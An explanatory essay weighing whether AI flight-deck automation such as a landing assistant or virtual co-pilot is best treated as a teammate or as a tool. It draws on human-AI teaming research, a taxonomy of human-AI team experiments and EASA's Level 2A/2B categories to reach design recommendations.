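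Interdependent work needs coordination, whether people, machines or both do the work. A designer who thinks of the landing assistant as a motorised lever will probably concentrate on how the pilot commands it, while one who thinks of it as a crew member is more likely to ask what it should report unprompted and what happens when the pilot falls behind.

Research on human teams goes back more than three decades and offers tested ideas for answering such questions, including shared mental models and volunteering information before a colleague needs it. The National Academies recommend drawing on this work. They count an AI system as a team member if it takes on a role and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members. They also report that a synthetic pilot that demonstrated good coordination could subtly coach its human crew, and that similar coaching improved teamwork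 in mock resuscitations.

O'Neill and colleagues (2022) wrote an often-cited definition of a *human-autonomy team*, an older name for much the same idea as a human-AI team. Their co-author McNeese lists the criteria in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*. At least two members must work interdependently towards a common goal, and at least one must be an autonomous agent with a unique role and a significant degree of agency. O'Neill and colleagues set the minimum at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, where the computer carries out its own suggestion once a person approves. A system that only displays "flaps 2" is therefore a tool, while one that moves the flaps when the pilot presses a button to approve could be a teammate. This minimum is close to EASA's boundary between Level 1 and Level 2.

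The full definition also requires people to recognise the agent as a team member. The same landing assistant could therefore be a teammate to one pilot and a tool to another, which makes the definition awkward for a regulator to apply.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, contrast how a pilot might see an autopilot and a drone wingman. The pilot sets an autopilot's heading much as a passenger chooses a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the autopilot's behaviour is rigid and easy to verify, whereas the pilot has to believe that the drone will help when needed. Lyons and colleagues argue that people who must rely on a machine in this second way fall back on social habits that evolved for cooperation, and that designers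 should support those habits. They also accept that people may not need a social relationship with a machine whose actions they can predict precisely. By that reasoning, the team model is less useful for a Level 2A assistant with fixed tasks than for a virtual co-pilot.

### The case against it

Groom and Nass (2007) compared robots with what human teams require of their members, and argued that robots lack a sense of self and humanlike *mental models*, the internal pictures people use to understand and predict a situation. People might therefore distrust robots and reject them from the team. For example, a tired first officer can recognise the effect on the crew and warn the captain, but a machine can do this only if its designers built in a way to detect and report its own decline.

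In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes the conclusion that "robots fail as teammates". He prefers to think of computers as powerful tools under human control, and calls remotely controlled devices with some automation "tele-bots". He objects that designers who imitate people neglect what computers do better. One team had a rescue robot send text messages describing what its camera showed, although the operators could have learned more, and faster, from the video. Designing a landing assistant to describe the movement of the flaps to the pilot could be the same mistake if a gauge would show it at a glance.

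Shneiderman also objects that the word "teammate" blurs responsibility, because a computer cannot be legally or morally accountable. He points out that the US Air Force stopped calling its drones "unmanned" and began calling them "remotely piloted" to make clear who was responsible. An airline that described its AI as a crew member could lead people to think the captain shared responsibility with it.

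Misplaced trust is a related worry. Shneiderman cites Lionel Robert's warning that when robots are humanlike, people may misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to take responsibility, and misjudge what they are suitable for. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, says in *Can AI Make the Team?* (Communications of the ACM) that calling an AI a partner mistakenly treats it as human. But he thinks people can trust AI too little as well as too much, and mentions doctors who discounted its advice too heavily and courts that relied too much on it in sentencing. Replacing "partner" with "tool" might reduce overreliance but make people more likely to discount the AI's advice too heavily.

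### How each side replies

The National Academies argue that a teammate need not be human, since people and animals form good teams. They advise against giving AI humanlike features. They also say that calling an AI a teammate does not settle who controls it, since a team can have a member who obeys every order.

This answer works well for designers, who can read the definition, but less well for operators. A dog handler does not expect the dog to notice a wrong altitude, but a pilot who hears "teammate" will probably think of a first officer, who would. In an experiment by Nass and colleagues (1996), people who worked interdependently with a computer thought its information was better and conformed to it more than people who did not. O'Neill and colleagues cite this as evidence that interdependence makes people see a machine as a teammate. It also gives some reason for concern, because a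 pilot who conforms to the AI more readily is less likely to catch its mistakes.

AI has improved a great deal since Groom and Nass wrote, but in 2022 the National Academies thought that coordinating like a very good team would require an AI with a deep model of its human partners, including how they vary from day to day. They called this "likely an optimistic goal".

Shneiderman concedes that users may call their computers teammates and that designers can borrow proven features from the team model. His own model fits some systems better than others. It fits the da Vinci surgical robot, one of his main examples, well because a surgeon guides the instruments and is clearly in control. A landing assistant is more like NASA's Mars rovers, another of his examples, which avoid obstacles by themselves between commands. But the rovers have dozens of operators on the ground, while the assistant would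 have one busy pilot.

Thinking of automation as mere equipment is also risky. If the designers of MCAS had asked what a first officer would say while repeatedly pushing the nose down, they might have seen that the system needed to send the pilots a message.

Bruni et al., who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose *sidekick* as another metaphor. A sidekick is clearly subordinate, which suits Level 2A, but the word still suggests a person.

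### Five kinds of team

One reason the debate is hard to settle is that researchers use "human-AI team" for very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers that described 54 experiments. They classified each experiment with a scheme that psychologists had developed for human teams. Its main dimensions are:

- **Interdependence.** Members may contribute separately (*pooled*), take turns (*sequential*), go back and forth in pairs (*reciprocal*) or all work together at once (*intensive*).
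- **Roles.** In a *functional* structure, members cannot do each other's jobs. In a *divisional* structure, they could swap.
- **Leadership.** An outsider may lead, or one member (*designated*), or members in turn (*temporary*), or several at once (*distributed*).
- **Communication.** Messages may pass through a central member (*hub-and-wheel*), go up and down a hierarchy (*chain*) or flow freely (*star*).
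- **Life span.** The team may form for one event (*ad hoc*) or last for a long time.

Hughes and Habli grouped experiments that matched on the first four dimensions. They recorded life span and physical location but did not use them for grouping, because both were hard to apply to an AI in an experiment. Five groups contained at least three experiments:

| Cluster | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Communication | Experiments |
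|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 2 | Sequential | Functional | Designated | Chain | 18 |
| Ad hoc Dependency | 3 or more | Intensive | Functional | Distributed | Star | 11 |
| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | 2 | Reciprocal | Functional | Designated | Chain | 6 |
| Paired Equanimity | 2 | Reciprocal | Divisional | Distributed | Star | 4 |
| Group Equanimity | 3 or more | Intensive | Divisional | Distributed | Star | 3 |

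In a typical AI Assistant experiment, the AI suggests a label for a picture and a person, who could do the whole task alone, makes the final decision. In Forced Dependency experiments, neither the person nor the AI can complete the task alone, as in a cooking game where they control different steps. In Paired Equanimity experiments, both do the same job, such as driving cars to score goals in the video game *Rocket League*.

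Hughes and Habli doubt that results transfer between such different teams. A finding about shared leadership in *Rocket League*, for example, is unlikely to help with picture labelling, where the person always makes the final decision. Of the experiments described earlier, Bansal's study of explanations belongs to the AI Assistant cluster, and the emergency-services game with the silent AI belongs to Ad hoc Dependency.

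The doubt is reasonable, but Hughes and Habli did not test it, because they compared the designs of the experiments and not their results. One researcher assigned all the labels, and some are debatable. For example, the emergency-services game is labelled as having free-flowing communication, although its AI sent no messages. The scheme includes non-verbal communication, which may explain the label.

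They also ask how many of these teams should count as teams. If a team member must be more than a tool and have unique abilities, the AI Assistant cluster and both Equanimity clusters would drop out, which would remove 25 of the 54 experiments (46%).

### Where EASA's levels fit

The table below is an illustrative attempt to classify EASA's levels, which Hughes and Habli did not do. It uses the landing assistant as the example for Level 2A and a virtual co-pilot with one human pilot for Level 2B.

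| Dimension | Level 2A | Level 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Mostly sequential: the AI announces, the pilot checks, the AI acts | Reciprocal |
| Roles | Functional: the pilot could set the flaps, but the AI could not do the pilot's whole job | Functional overall, but divisional for tasks that either can take |
| Leadership | Designated: the pilot has full authority | Partly distributed, though the pilot can override |
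| Communication | Chain: reports go up and commands come down | Star |
| Life span | Long-term | Long-term |

Level 2A therefore has the same profile as the AI Assistant cluster. The match is misleading because the scheme has no dimension for who carries out the action, which is the difference between EASA's Levels 1 and 2. The AI gave advice in 15 of the cluster's 18 experiments, whereas a Level 2A system acts, so the cluster's results may not transfer to Level 2A.

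Level 2B is harder to classify. If its roles are functional and its leadership is distributed, it matches only two of the 54 experiments, one about rescuing disaster victims and one about designing a fitness app. If the pilot's override makes leadership designated and communication a chain, it belongs in Forced Dependency. In the experiment closest to an airliner's flight deck, an AI suggested alternative airports to two people during an emergency. No other experiment had the same combination of features.

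Life span is another mismatch, because an airline would use either system for years, while most experiments outside the AI Assistant cluster represented teams that form for one task. An airline crew is in between. Two pilots may meet for the first time on the day of a flight, but they follow procedures that last for decades.

### EASA's middle position

NASA researchers described an operator and an intelligent system as a team in 1991, but EASA called human-AI teaming a "groundbreaking" concept when it announced Issue 02. EASA adopted the word "teaming" but not all of its associations, since it still avoids attributing awareness to the machine and holds the operator accountable.

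EASA's Level 2A also does not meet some definitions of a team. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta et al., 2023) requires a team to have a common goal, roles that adapt during the work, mutual communication, shared situation awareness, shared mental models and trust. Level 2B comes much closer to this definition than Level 2A, which does not require a shared goal, adaptable roles or shared situation awareness.

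Berretta and colleagues also treat collaboration as closer contact than cooperation, and reserve "teaming" for the closest form, which includes social bonding. EASA does not require bonding at either Level 2A (cooperation) or Level 2B (collaboration). A Level 2A system meets O'Neill's definition more easily, but it is still doubtful whether the system and the pilot share a goal and whether the pilot recognizes the system as a team member.

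EASA's compromise is sensible because its requirements do not depend on whether a system counts as a teammate. For example, a manufacturer has to provide an override for its landing assistant either way. But a reader who takes "teaming" literally may expect a Level 2A system to notice the pilot's mistakes, which the Level 2A definition does not require.

### Design decisions that depend on the model

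Some design choices do change with the model:

| Decision | Designed as a tool | Designed as a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| What the system volunteers | The state of its own tasks | Also doubts about the pilot's actions |
| How it communicates | Gauges, tones and short labels | Ordinary language, including questions |
| Who can start a change of tasks | The pilot | The pilot or the system |
| How pilots train with it | As with other equipment | As a crew, including practice in disagreeing with it |

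Other requirements stay the same. The pilot still needs clear feedback, time for a veto and an independent check on the flaps, and investigators still need recordings. An airline that wants to remove the first officer still has to compare the new arrangement with two trained pilots, even if it calls the AI a tool.

Designers can combine entries from different columns of the table. The team model is most useful for finding work that a task list leaves out, such as the speed call-out that disappeared when the landing assistant replaced the pilot monitoring. The tool model is better for deciding how to present the system, because a humanlike manner can suggest abilities it lacks. For example, the assistant could call "speed" when the aircraft is too fast, as a colleague would, but in a plainly synthetic voice and without a human name.
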